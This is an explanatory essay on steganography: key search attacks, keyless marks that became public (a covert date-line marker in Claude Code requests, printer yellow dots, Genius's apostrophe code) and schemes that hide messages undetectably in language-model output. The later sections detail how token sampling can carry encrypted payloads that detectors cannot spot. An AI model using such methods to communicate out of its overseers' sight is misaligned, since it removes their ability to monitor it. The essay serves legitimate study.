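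A long random key defeats this search because there are too many keys to try. Even a warden who could try them all would find, for any five-letter word, a key that produces it. Shannon described this ambiguity in ciphers, where a short intercepted message usually has several plausible solutions and a longer one narrows them down to one.

Alice can make the search harder by encrypting NORTH under a second key before she embeds it. The right password then yields bits that look as random as those from a wrong password. A warden searching for a recognisable message has to try every encryption key with every password, so a million of each means a trillion combinations.

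Fridrich, Goljan and Soukal (2004), in *Searching for the stego-key*, found a way around this for a wide range of picture schemes. As in the keyed pixel scheme described earlier, a *stego key* sets the payload's path through the picture. If the payload fills a tenth of the picture, only about one element in ten along a wrong path carries payload, while every element along the right path does, so the right path's statistics stand out from those of every other path. The warden can therefore recognise the right stego key without making sense of the bits it yields, and the work depends only on the number of stego keys, however good the encryption.

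The attack works poorly at both extremes. If the payload fills the whole picture, every path consists entirely of payload-carrying elements and the right one no longer stands out. If the payload is tiny, the path is too short to measure. (The synonym scheme uses all 40 places, so it has no path to find.) Zhang and Li, in *On the Unicity Distance of Stego Key*, give a formula for how much data an attacker needs before only one key fits. Let *r* be the share of pixels that carry payload. Since about half the payload bits already match, the embedder changes a share *r*/2 of the pixels. The minimum number of pixels is

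key length in bits ÷ (H(*r*/2) − *r*),

where H(*x*) is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability *x*. The bracket is the room that the embedding leaves unused, and it shrinks to nothing as *r* approaches 0 or 1. For a 32-bit key, the formula gives about 100 pixels when the payload fills 40% of the picture, about 900 when it fills 1% and about 3,200 when it fills 99%.

These are lower limits, derived for an attacker who also has the original picture, and Zhang and Li use them only to show the trend. They also recovered keys from a real hiding program, Hide and Seek 4.1. An ordinary photograph has millions of pixels, so even an attack that needs many times the minimum will rarely run short of data. A large number of possible keys can still protect the sender. By the formula, finding a 128-bit key takes only four times as many pixels as finding a 32-bit one, but a computer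 testing a million keys per second would try every 32-bit key in 72 minutes and every 128-bit key in about 10²⁵ years.

Many real programs have been closer to the 72-minute case. Cisco's *Steganographic Key Leakage Through Payload Metadata* summarises a 2014 paper by Andrew Ker and a colleague. They argue that attackers can typically try all of a steganographic program's keys, because the program either derives its key from a guessable passphrase or starts its random-number generator from a 32-bit number. Their attacks use data that the program stores alongside the payload, such as the message's length.

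Suppose a program stores the payload's length as a 32-bit number in a picture with room for a million bits. A wrong key gives a random length, which is usually far too big to fit. Of the 4.3 billion possible keys, about a million give a length that fits. If the sender used the same key for a second picture, only about 230 of those also give a possible length there. With a third picture, the attacker is almost certainly left with only the right key, without having decrypted anything. Cisco's summary calls key reuse notorious, so it is reasonable to assume the attacker has several pictures made with the same key.

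A weak key can therefore expose even a payload that the warden's statistical tests would miss. *Forensic Steganalysis*, a 2005 sequel by Fridrich, Goljan, Soukal and Holotyak, reported that the key search works on messages well below the size that known tests could detect. According to the Cisco summary, an extracted message would also prove in court that somebody used steganography, whereas statistical tests have error rates too high to prove it.

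### Does steganography break the rule?

The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* describes steganography as completely dependent on obscurity, "in direct violation of Kerckhoffs's principle", because anyone who learns the technique can read the message. This is true of writing in milk between the lines, the second-letter rule, and the 40 synonyms without a key. The textbook recommends also encrypting the message. Its example is Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Gold Bug", in which the finder of a treasure map has to reveal the invisible ink, break a cipher, and then solve a riddle.

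Researchers who design hiding schemes generally hold that hiding a payload should not depend on keeping the method secret. Provos says that classical systems did depend on a secret method, but that modern ones aim to be undetectable to anyone without the key. Zhang and Li apply Kerckhoffs's principle directly, saying that a scheme's security should rest only on the secrecy of the stego key.

The textbook's claim is too broad because it leaves out keyed schemes. With a long random key, Alice can publish the synonym list and the rule, and the warden still can't read NORTH. But the researchers are describing a goal, and a key alone is not enough to reach it. Alice's keyed text is safe from discovery only as long as the warden does not know that people prefer the first word 80% of the time. Kerckhoffs objected to relying on this kind of secret. This one is worse than a codebook because the warden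 can work it out from a collection of ordinary letters and Alice can't change it.

Provos's own program, OutGuess, shows how hard the goal is to reach. It used a secret key to encrypt the message and scatter it over a picture, and an existing statistical test failed to detect the hidden message. Provos then devised a stronger test that did detect it, and made OutGuess change more bits to restore the counts that this test measures. The following year, according to Binghamton University's *Publications*, Fridrich, Goljan and Hogea published *Attacking the OutGuess*.

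## What happened when decoders of keyless payloads became public?

Unlike OutGuess, the four payloads below had no key. How useful each one remained after its method became public depended mostly on who had to act to remove it.

### A date line in Claude Code

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. It runs on a developer's own computer, works on the files there and sends requests to Anthropic's Claude models. Each request includes a system prompt, a block of background instructions that users rarely look at, and one line of it gives the date. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic began using that line to report on the user as well. The payload recorded whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone, and whether it sent its requests through an address that Anthropic associated with China or with reselling Claude. (This mark went into requests on their way to the model,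 unlike the keyed watermark in text that Claude writes.)

Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, printed the code that did this. It first looked at a setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which people use to send requests through a company gateway or a reseller instead of straight to Anthropic. If the setting was empty or pointed to Anthropic, the date line stayed ordinary, even on a computer in Shanghai. Otherwise the program made three yes-or-no checks:

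- whether the address was on a list of domains
- whether it contained one of eleven keywords, such as "deepseek" or "moonshot", most of them names of Chinese AI companies and their services
- whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi

The first two answers together selected one of four look-alike characters for the apostrophe in "Today's", and the third changed the dashes in the date to slashes. Four apostrophes and two separators make eight states, or three bits. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, reproduced the function and ran it with different settings:

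| Requests go to | Time zone | Character in "Today's" | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| api.anthropic.com | Berlin | straight apostrophe (U+0027) | 2026-06-30 |
| proxyai.com | Berlin | right single quotation mark (U+2019) | 2026-06-30 |
| api.deepseek.com | Berlin | modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) | 2026-06-30 |
| deepseek.cn | Shanghai | modifier letter prime (U+02B9) | 2026/06/30 |

The codes in brackets are the numbers computers use to tell the characters apart. The last address matches both lists because the first of the 147 entries on the domain list is "cn", which covers every address ending in .cn.

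Anthropic had disguised the lists so that searching the program for "baidu.com" would find nothing. It combined each character's code with the number 91 using exclusive-or, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The letters "cn" have the codes 99 and 110, which become 56 and 53, the codes for the characters "85". Applying 91 again restores "cn". The number 91 works like a key, but every copy of the program contained it, so it protected the lists only from a casual search.

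Two people made the marker public. A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 discovered it on 30 June, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (2026), and The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) credits that user with exposing it first. Thereallo, a web developer who had been inspecting the program for privacy reasons, published a fuller account the same day. Other reports, such as Belanger's *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (2026), credit Thereallo.

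These people had Anthropic's embedder but not its decoder, which presumably ran on the company's servers. In a keyless scheme, anyone who can read the embedder can work out the decoder. A key would not have helped Anthropic much, because users would still have had the program that computed the mark and could have watched what it did under different settings.

Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the marker on X, calling it "an experiment we launched in March". He said it was meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against *distillation*, which is training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and it had accused several Chinese companies of distilling them. Belanger cites a *Washington Post* finding that resellers sold subscriptions worth $100 a month for as little as $12. Shihipar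 also said that the team had since built stronger protections and that "we've actually been meaning to take this down for a while". No public evidence settles whether that is true, though the version that Anthropic signed on 29 June still contained the code. A week after the discovery, Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) noted that the company had published no detailed account of the episode. The marker can't have been a response to a US government order of 12 June, as Malwarebytes suggested it might have been, because users already had the code in April.

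Schmalbach compared successive versions and found an ordinary date line in 2.1.90 and the marker in 2.1.91, which came out on 2 April. The March date therefore probably refers to the start of the work inside Anthropic. Shihipar promised a full rollback of the marker in "tomorrow's release". 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*, expected that release on 2 July, while 屠 (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, gave 1 July. Version 2.1.198 fits both dates because Anthropic posted it at 20:45 on 1 July, when it was already 2 July in Beijing. Some press reports say version 2.1.197 removed the marker, but that version came out on 30 June, and The Next Web says the team merged the change on 1 July. Anthropic did not mention the marker in its notes for either version, so the case for 2.1.198 rests on the dates.

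The marker had been running for 89 days when developers exposed it. Thereallo pointed out that anyone who knew about it could avoid it by changing the address or the time zone, or by altering the program. A reseller could remove the mark for all its customers by rewriting the date line on its own server. The mark could then catch only people who had not heard of it or had no reason to hide, such as developers using an unusual but legitimate gateway. Outdated copies of the program would still add it.

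More people can now read the marker in old requests, too. Schmalbach notes that any reseller or gateway that receives a request can see the marker in it. One that kept its logs can now look up which of its customers Claude Code had placed in a Chinese time zone. He did not capture live traffic, and Anthropic received the marker only if the gateway passed the prompt on unchanged. If Anthropic only wanted a snapshot of which resellers were operating, three months of requests could have provided one before the marker was exposed. The exposure did damage trust in the company. The Chinese technology group Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused of a large distillation campaign, banned its staff from using Claude Code from 10 July, citing "back-door risks".

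### Yellow dots from colour printers

Anthropic could stop marking requests by issuing one release, but printer makers had built a similar mark into machines they had already sold. Many colour laser printers put a pattern of tiny yellow dots, almost invisible on white paper, on every page. The dots identify the printer and often record when it printed the page. Manufacturers added the dots to help governments trace counterfeit money, and the US Secret Service has acknowledged an arrangement with some manufacturers.

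In Xerox's DocuColor printers, the dots sit in a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, which the printer repeats over the whole sheet. The lower seven places in a column stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a reader adds up the places that have a dot. Five columns hold the minute, hour, day, month and year, and four more hold the printer's serial number, two digits in each. The top row holds check dots. The printer adds one wherever a column would otherwise have an even number of dots, so a reader can tell when a dot has gone missing. A page printed at 12:50 on 21 June 2005 carries these five columns:

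| Value of the place | Minute (50) | Hour (12) | Day (21) | Month (6) | Year (05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| check | | ● | | ● | ● |
| 64 | | | | | |
| 32 | ● | | | | |
| 16 | ● | | ● | | |
| 8 | | ● | | | |
| 4 | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 2 | ● | | | ● | |
| 1 | | | ● | | ● |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, worked out the code by comparing test pages that supporters had printed on many machines, and published it in October 2005. Since the printers do not encrypt the numbers, anyone with a magnifying glass and a blue light could then read them on a DocuColor page. Linking the serial number to a person still requires other information, such as sales or service records.

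Printers kept adding the dots to people's pages after the code was published. In June 2017, almost twelve years later, the news site *The Intercept* published scans of a secret report that Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked. Robert Graham, a security researcher, found the dots in the scans and decoded them to learn that the pages had been printed on 9 May at 6:20. The dots may have played no part in Winner's arrest. According to the FBI's affidavit, NSA logs showed that six people had printed the report, and one of them had emailed the news site from her work computer. Graham could read the dots only because the code was public. Publishing it had warned leakers, but it had also given every employer and journalist a tracing tool that previously only the manufacturers and the police had.

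In 2018, a team at the Technical University of Dresden (Timo Richter, Stephan Escher, Dagmar Schönfeld and Thorsten Strufe) gave leakers a better defence. They studied pages from more than a hundred printers by 18 manufacturers, found a previously undescribed tracking pattern, and released DEDA, a free toolkit that finds, reads and masks the dots. Software cannot easily stop a printer from adding dots, so DEDA hides them among extra ones. The user prints and scans a test sheet, and DEDA uses the scan to locate the printer's grid and add yellow dots in the empty positions. The original pattern is still on the paper, but a reader can't tell which dots belong to it. DEDA can also erase the dots from a scanned page.

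Colour laser printers were still printing tracking marks when researchers last looked closely. The Dresden team described the dots as present in nearly all modern models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation stopped updating its list of printers and warned in 2017 that all recent colour laser printers probably add some kind of tracking code, perhaps without yellow dots. A printer that is missing from the list, or listed as free of dots, may therefore still mark its pages. These findings are eight or nine years old, but many of the machines are still in use, and no manufacturer is known to have stopped adding the marks.

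### Apostrophes in song lyrics

Genius, a website where users transcribe song lyrics, used an apostrophe code well before Claude Code did. It suspected that Google was showing its transcriptions in the box above search results, so around 2016 it started marking them so that copies could be traced back to Genius.

Genius mixed straight and curly apostrophes in a fixed order, the same for every song. If one kind is read as a Morse dot and the other as a dash, the sequence spells "red handed" in 22 apostrophes. Morse code also needs gaps between letters, which the apostrophes don't mark, so someone who did not know the phrase could split the sequence into letters in many ways. Genius already knew the sequence and only had to check whether the apostrophes in Google's copy matched it. If an independent transcriber picked each apostrophe at random, all 22 would match about once in 4.2 million songs.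 Most people use one kind throughout, so a real coincidence is even less likely.

Genius published the decoder in a June 2019 *Wall Street Journal* report as evidence for its accusation. It said it had found its pattern in more than a hundred songs on Google. Google answered that it licensed its lyrics from other companies. One of them, LyricFind, said its staff might have unknowingly picked up Genius's versions from another source.

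From then on, one find-and-replace command could strip the mark from any lyrics a company copied. Copies made earlier still counted as evidence, and Genius used them when it sued Google and LyricFind in December 2019. The suit also described a second mark, in which Genius had replaced the 15th, 16th, 19th and 25th spaces of a song with a special space of almost the same width. If ordinary spaces are read as dots and special ones as dashes, the 14 spaces starting with the 15th spell "genius" in Morse code. Genius could easily change the encoding because it controlled the text on its own site, but the new mark also had no key, so it lasted only until someone described it.

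Genius lost the case because the courts held that its claims amounted to copyright claims, and the songwriters and publishers owned the copyright in the lyrics. The courts did not reject the evidence of copying. The mark had shown where the text came from, but that did not give Genius any right to stop others from using it.

### A picture inside a picture

In these three cases the payload was a few words or less. Some hiding schemes based on neural networks put an entire picture inside another of the same size. These schemes are steganography, not watermarking. The HiNet paper claims "high security" for one such scheme. Shumeet Baluja, who designed an earlier one, said that with so much hidden data he was trying to conceal only what the message showed, not that it existed.

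HiNet is an *invertible* network, so the same network can run forwards to hide a picture and backwards to recover it. It changes the cover and the secret picture in turn. Suppose a number from the cover is 100 and one from the secret is 40. The network computes a function of 40, gets 3, and adds it to the cover, which becomes 103. Then it computes a function of 103, gets 25, and adds it to the secret, which becomes 65. (The real network also rescales the secret number in this step.) To undo this, the recipient computes the function of 103 again, gets 25, and subtracts it from 65 to recover 40. The function of 40 is again 3, and subtracting that from 103 gives 100. The functions can be as complicated as the designer likes, because nobody has to run them in reverse.

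After 16 such rounds, the first number belongs to the marked picture and the second to a leftover that the sender throws away. To run the network backwards, the recipient uses random noise in place of the leftover. That noise is the only input that might have served as a key, but Mallet and Bas (2026), in *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography*, replaced it with zeros and still recovered a good copy of the hidden picture. Anyone with the trained network can therefore read any payload made with it.

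The designers published the decoder by putting the trained networks online with their papers, as is normal in machine learning research. A sender could train a private copy and keep it secret, in effect using the network as the key. Mallet and Bas doubt this would be enough, because the building blocks are well known and an adversary might analyse them. They do not demonstrate an attack on a private network, but they show that a warden can learn something without any network.

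Mallet and Bas first split each of the three colour channels into four layers, from coarse shapes to fine detail. They then recombine the resulting 12 layers into 12 new ones, ordered by how much of the picture's variation each accounts for. The strongest new layers show mainly the cover, while traces of the hidden picture appear in the weak ones. They take two of the weak layers and apply *independent component analysis*, which separates mixed signals, such as two voices recorded by two microphones. The result is often visibly related to the hidden picture. To detect marked pictures automatically, they describe each of the two separated signals by four numbers (its average, spread, lopsidedness and heaviness of tails) and train a classifier on the resulting eight.

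The experiment covered five schemes, with 2,500 marked pictures from each and an equal number of ordinary pictures, so random guessing would be right half the time. It also included an older general-purpose test that uses far more statistical features.

| Scheme | Accuracy with eight numbers | Accuracy of the older test |
|---|---|---|
| HiNet | 80.3% | 99.0% |
| PRIS | 84.6% | 99.96% |
| DeepMIH | 82.6% | 99.9% |
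| Baluja | 61.8% | 80.1% |
| Weng | 75.0% | 99.6% |

Mallet and Bas note that most papers proposing such schemes include detection tests, and that some report the marked pictures as very hard to detect. Mallet and Bas found strong evidence of the opposite. The square-root law gives good reason to believe their results, since a payload as big as its cover far exceeds what the law allows.

A warden in the field would do worse than the table suggests, because he might not know which scheme to train on and marked pictures would be rare. Suppose one picture in a thousand carries a payload and his test is wrong 1% of the time, whether or not the picture is marked. Out of a million pictures, he correctly flags 990 and wrongly flags 9,990, so only about one flagged picture in eleven is marked. He can then run the public decoder on all 10,980 and see which yield a recognisable second picture, whereas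 with a keyed scheme he would have only his statistical test.

These schemes can still hide a picture from someone who isn't checking. Mallet and Bas suggest adding a secret key and training the network to resist detection, but call this only a first step.

### Why some marks outlasted their secrecy

Publication immediately ended the secrecy of all four payloads, but it did not end their usefulness to the same degree. Alice is in trouble if a single warden learns the method, whereas printer dots remain useful if even one counterfeiter has not heard of them or does not bother to mask them. To avoid being traced, a person has to find out about the mark and care enough to act on every page. Anthropic's marker was still readable and could also have gone on catching careless resellers, but Anthropic withdrew it under public pressure.

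A mark becomes weaker evidence once its method is public. Anyone can now type lyrics with Genius's apostrophes or print a page with somebody else's serial number in yellow dots, and a gateway could add the "Chinese AI lab" apostrophe to an innocent customer's requests. Copies that reliably date from before publication have little or none of this problem, since few people would then have known what to forge. This helped Genius, which had gathered its examples before it explained the pattern.

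The four cases are a poor guide to how long a keyless payload usually stays secret, because they include only markers that somebody exposed. Claude Code's marker lasted three months, Genius's about three years, and the printer dots, by Xerox's account of when it developed them, about two decades. A marker that has gone unnoticed since 2010 would raise the average. The ways these markers came to light also favour certain kinds of marker. Claude Code's users had the embedding program on their own machines, printer owners could print as many test pages as they liked, and Genius chose to reveal its own mark. Outsiders would have much less to work with if a company added a keyless marker on its own servers to documents that few people see. Even among printers, which activists had been studying since 2005, the Dresden team found a new pattern thirteen years later.

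## Can a message stay hidden when everyone knows the method?

A message can stay hidden even when everyone knows the method, as long as the sender can make marked objects appear with the same probabilities as ordinary ones. Alice's keyed synonyms kept NORTH unreadable, but their even split revealed that she was hiding a message. Since 1998, researchers have worked out what it takes to remove such clues and proved that it is possible, and language models have made it practical.

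### What the warden can learn from a letter

A proof needs an exact definition of "hidden". Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gives the classic one, which he first presented at a workshop in 1998. His warden knows how likely every possible letter is to come from an innocent writer and how likely it is to come from Alice's scheme, and has to decide which of them produced the letter in his hand. Cachin measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities by their *relative entropy*:

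D = Σ P(c) × log₂(P(c) ÷ Q(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that an ordinary cover is object c, Q(c) is the probability that a marked object is c, and the sum runs over all possible objects. D is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if D is at most ε, and perfectly secure if D is 0.

The value of ε limits how well any warden can do. A warden who never raises a false alarm must let every ordinary letter through, and he lets each of Alice's letters through with some probability β. Sorting letters into those he accuses and those he lets through can't increase the relative entropy, which for these two groups is log₂(1/β). So log₂(1/β) is at most ε, and β is at least 2^(−ε). With ε at 0.01, he misses at least 99.3% of Alice's letters. With ε at 1, he misses at least half, and with ε at 10, at least about one in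 a thousand.

Cachin's more general bound covers wardens who accept some false alarms. If ε is 0.01 and both kinds of error are equally common, the warden is wrong at least 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The protection weakens as Alice sends more letters, because the relative entropies of independent letters add up. A thousand letters at 0.01 each total 10. Only a scheme with a relative entropy of exactly 0 stays safe no matter how much Alice writes.

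In the keyed synonym scheme, Alice splits her choices between synonyms 50–50 instead of the usual 80–20. This gives D = 0.28 for each place and 11.1 for the whole letter, far above 0.

Cachin warns that a security proof under his definition depends on how accurately we describe what innocent people send. If ordinary covers were strings of random bits, an encrypted message would be perfectly hidden among them, but a warden would not let prisoners send each other random bits.

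### Drafting until the key gives the right bit

Cachin's bounds hold even against a warden with unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) uses a game to define security against a warden with realistic limits. The warden knows the whole method except the key, and can look at as many ordinary covers as he likes. He then submits messages he has chosen and gets covers back. Either all the covers hide his messages or all are ordinary covers of the same length, and he has to guess which. His *advantage* is the difference between how often he guesses that the covers hide messages when they do and how often he guesses this when they don't. The scheme is secure if every warden with feasible computing power has a negligible advantage.

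Anderson and Petitcolas had already sketched a way to win this game. A keyed function turns each sentence that Alice types into a single bit, and her word processor beeps if it isn't the next bit of her message. She then rewrites the sentence, which happens about every other time. Hopper and colleagues proved the security of a similar procedure, known as *rejection sampling*. To send one bit:

1. Alice draws a cover just as she would if she had nothing to hide.
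2. She feeds the key, a running count and the cover into a pseudorandom function, which returns 0 or 1.
3. If the result is the bit she wants, she sends the cover.
4. If not, she draws another cover and sends it, whatever bit it gives.

Bob applies the same function to whatever he receives. The running count, which need not be secret, lets the same cover represent different bits at different times.

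Suppose the cover is one choice between "big", which people write 80% of the time, and "large". The function gives each word its own bit, so there are four equally likely cases:

| Words that give the wanted bit | Alice sends "big" | Bob reads the right bit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 100% |
| Only "big" | 96% | 96% |
| Only "large" | 64% | 36% |
| Neither | 80% | 0% |
| Average | 80% | 58% |

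Alice now writes "big" exactly as often as everyone else, and this match doesn't depend on the particular numbers. "Big" reaches Bob either as an accepted first draw or as a replacement for a rejected one, and each route contributes half of the word's natural 80%.

Bob, however, does little better than guessing. Extra draws would help him, but they would also make the hidden message easier for the warden to detect. With three draws, Bob is right 62% of the time and the share of "big" falls to 77.6%. If Alice kept drawing indefinitely, the share would fall to 65%, because whenever only "large" fitted, she would draw until it came up. Hopper and colleagues therefore require covers with more variety. If no single cover has a probability above one half, two draws fail at most three times in eight, and an error-correcting code can correct the failures.

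Alice can get far more variety by treating the whole letter, with all its 40 places, as one cover. Two drafts then agree in every place only about once in five million times, so each new draft is practically a fresh coin flip. If she allows herself *k* drafts, she fails only when all of them give the wrong bit, which has probability (½)^*k*:

| Drafts allowed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
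| Chance of failure | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% | one in a million |

On average she writes two drafts. The letter she sends is an ordinary draft that happened to give the right bit, so it has about 32 first words, like anyone else's. The warden's counting test caught 98% of her letters under the old scheme. It now flags about 2% of them, the same rate as for everyone else's.

The proof replaces the pseudorandom function with a truly random one. Alice's letters then have exactly the natural probabilities, so no warden can distinguish them from ordinary letters. A warden who succeeds against the real scheme has therefore found a way to tell the pseudorandom function from a random one, which is supposed to be infeasible. Hopper and colleagues conclude that secure steganography exists if and only if one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and ordinary secret-key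 encryption also depends on their existence.

Hiding a message this way allows only a tiny payload. At one bit per letter, Alice needs 40 letters to send NORTH. If she uses a function that returns eight bits instead of one, five letters are enough, but she needs about 256 drafts for each, like Kalker's photographer waiting for the right hash. Each additional bit per letter doubles the number of drafts. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford (2009), in the journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, prove that she can't avoid this growth if she can only draw covers without knowing their probabilities. The randomness in a letter also limits its payload. A choice with 80–20 odds contains only 0.72 bits of randomness, so a letter with 40 such choices contains about 29 bits, and no perfectly hidden scheme could fit all 40 bits of NORTH into it.

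Hopper and colleagues trust the drawing step least, because their proofs need independent draws and a person who has just rejected one draft will probably write the next one differently on purpose. They warn that a real warden would exploit this.

### Hiding a message with a public key

So far, Alice and Bob have needed to share a secret before their arrest. Anderson wrote that people widely believed steganography was impossible without a shared secret, and then showed how to do it.

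Alice can hide a message with a method everyone knows if the hidden bits look random. She encrypts the message with Bob's public key, using a cipher whose output looks random, and hides the result with a public function that has no key. If she hides bits in her choice of synonyms, the function could be whether she uses the second word of a pair an odd number of times. In ordinary letters, this count is odd 49.7% of the time over a group of ten places, and over all 40 places the probability differs from one half by less than one in a billion. Alice redrafts until the function gives her next encrypted bit. The warden can compute the same bits, but he gets a random-looking string from her letters and from everybody else's. Bob tries his private key on every string, and only he finds a message.

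Von Ahn and Hopper (2004), in *Public-Key Steganography*, turned this into a scheme with a proof. In their example, a government employee wants to leak a story to a reporter. The reporter can print a public key in the newspaper every day, because only the employee has to avoid suspicion. The proof assumes the warden has limited computing power, since an unlimited warden could work out the private key from the public one.

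Anyone can write to Bob, so the warden can plant a message about an escape and watch whether Bob reacts. Alice can prevent this by putting a digital signature inside the encrypted payload. Von Ahn and Hopper found that a warden who can alter letters can still replace one of Alice's covers with a different one that gives the same bit. Bob then decodes a genuine, signed message and acts on it, which confirms the warden's suspicion. In their strongest scheme, the message and some random bits hidden with it determine the drafts, so Bob can regenerate the exact covers and ignore anything that differs. This works only for covers that a program can produce.

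### Language models supply the probabilities

A language model is such a program. It writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary for each position. A sender who knows these probabilities no longer needs hundreds of blind drafts.

To pick the next token, software normally divides a line from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each candidate and as long as its probability, and takes the candidate whose stretch contains a random number. Suppose "tea" covers 0 to 0.5, "coffee" 0.5 to 0.75 and "milk" 0.75 to 1. In binary, every number in the "tea" stretch starts with 0 after the point, those in the "coffee" stretch with 10, and those in the "milk" stretch with 11. An encrypted payload looks like random digits, so Alice can use it as the random number. If it starts with 10, she writes "coffee", and Bob, running the same model,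 recovers the 10.

Real probabilities are less tidy. If "tea" covered 0 to 0.6, some numbers in its stretch would start with 0 and others with 1, so Bob would learn no complete bit. Meteor (Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2021) embeds only the digits that all numbers in a stretch share and scrambles the rest afresh for the next token, which wastes some capacity. Discop (Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses shifted copies of the probabilities. To send one bit, Alice takes a random number from the shared key and moves it halfway along the line if the bit is 1. If both positions land on the same token, she can't send anything at that step. A third scheme, by de Witt and colleagues (2023), uses *minimum-entropy coupling*, which pairs possible payloads with possible texts as tightly as the probabilities allow. According to Yan and colleagues, this scheme leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but each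 additional bit in a block doubles the computation. They list Meteor as altering the probabilities slightly.

In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, Yan and Murawaki (2026) avoid the waste by never cutting the payload into bits. The letter N has the code 78, a number between 0 and 256. Suppose the first three candidate tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

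1. Alice shifts 78 by a random fraction of the range that comes from the key, say 0.6, and wraps round at the end if necessary. This gives 231.6.
2. She divides the range in proportion to the probabilities, into 0 to 128, 128 to 204.8, and 204.8 to 256. Her number is in the third part, so she writes the third token.
3. That part becomes the new range, and she repeats the process with a new shift and the probabilities of the next token.

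After a few tokens the range is so narrow that it identifies a single whole number. Bob retraces the ranges from the text, undoes the shifts in reverse order and gets 78. The shifts make every position in the range equally likely at each step, so each token appears with exactly the probability the model gave it. Yan and Murawaki measured a payload of around 100% of the text's randomness and speeds of up to 1,555 bits per second on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. At that speed, NORTH takes less than a thirtieth of a second.

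Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, reach nearly the same capacity by elimination. Alice and Bob each keep a list of up to about a million possible messages and use the key to assign a randomly drawn token to every one. Alice writes the token that belongs to her real message. Both then strike out all messages with a different token and extend the survivors by a further bit. At the end, a 20-bit check string from the key identifies the right message, with about a one in a million chance of error. Pang and Bai compared their scheme with earlier ones on Qwen2, a model with about seven billion parameters:

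| Scheme | Bits hidden per token | Share of available randomness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden message | none | none | 0.055 |
| Meteor (2021) | 0.96 | 59% | 0.055 |
| Discop (2023) | 0.74 | 44% | 0.163 |
| Discop with reordered tokens | 1.23 | 85% | 0.130 |
| SparSamp (2025) | 1.36 | 91% | 0.054 |
| List decoding (2026) | 1.60 | 99% | 0.052 |

Generating text with a hidden message is now about as fast as generating text without one. The word NORTH can be hidden in about 25 tokens. On Mistral, a model with more predictable output, list decoding hid 0.79 bits per token, so the same word takes about 50 tokens. Pang and Bai trained a detector on a thousand marked texts and a thousand ordinary ones from the same model. It scored around 50% against their scheme, about the same as guessing.

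### What the proofs leave out

The ordinary texts in both that test and the proofs come from the model. Yan and Murawaki distinguish two gaps a warden might notice, one between genuine letters and the model's normal text, and one between the model's normal text and the marked text. Schemes like theirs eliminate only the second gap. If prisoners normally write their own letters, a letter in the style of a language model is suspicious even without a payload. The proofs therefore suit a setting where machine-written text is already common.

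Bob also has to reproduce Alice's probabilities exactly. He needs the same model, the same prompt and access to the full list of probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Different computers can also round the same calculation differently. Bob receives only the text, so if Alice's model wrote "un" and then "able", and his software reads "unable" as one token, he gets the wrong probabilities from there on. Of the six remedies for this problem that Yan and colleagues compare, only SyncPool both guarantees a correct reading and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

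For the same reason, changing a single word can ruin the payload. Hopper and colleagues describe a method that can survive such edits but needs at least one whole cover for each bit. The key generates two covers for every bit, one meaning 0 and the other 1. Alice sends one of them, and Bob regenerates both and checks which one the edited letter resembles. If the wrong cover passes this check one time in ten, sending each bit three times cuts the errors to one in a thousand. They offer this as a proof that robust steganography can exist, and say that it looks impractical.

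*STEAD* (2026) reports that PSARS, a more recent robust scheme, carries 13.8 bits per 1,000 tokens on Qwen2, or 0.4% of the randomness in the text, and takes about 1.7 seconds per bit. At that rate, hiding the word NORTH would take some 2,900 tokens and over a minute. *STEAD* proposes a scheme with more capacity for diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. The scheme adds error correction and searches neighbouring positions for displaced tokens.

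### After a key leaks

All these proofs assume that the key stays secret. If the warden obtains a key that Alice and Bob share, he can find and read every letter in his archive that she marked with it, just as he could with a published keyless decoder. He could do much the same if he kept the archive until somebody broke the underlying cipher.

Leaking the hiding key does less damage if the message is encrypted with a separate key. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a case in which Alice leaks the hiding key on purpose. She posts a marked text to a mailing list. The warden, who can alter a limited share of the text, damages some of the payload, but an error-correcting code makes up for this. Once Bob has his copy, Alice announces the hiding key. Bob tries it on every message he has stored until he finds a string that his private key can decrypt. The warden can also try the hiding key and discover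 that he let through something suspicious, but he can't read the payload or tell which subscriber it was for.

In public-key steganography, leaking the recipient's secrets does more damage than leaking the sender's. A warden who searches Alice's cell finds Bob's public key, which he could have had anyway and which doesn't help him recognise which of her old letters hid messages. With Bob's private key, he could read the hidden messages of everyone who ever wrote to Bob under it.

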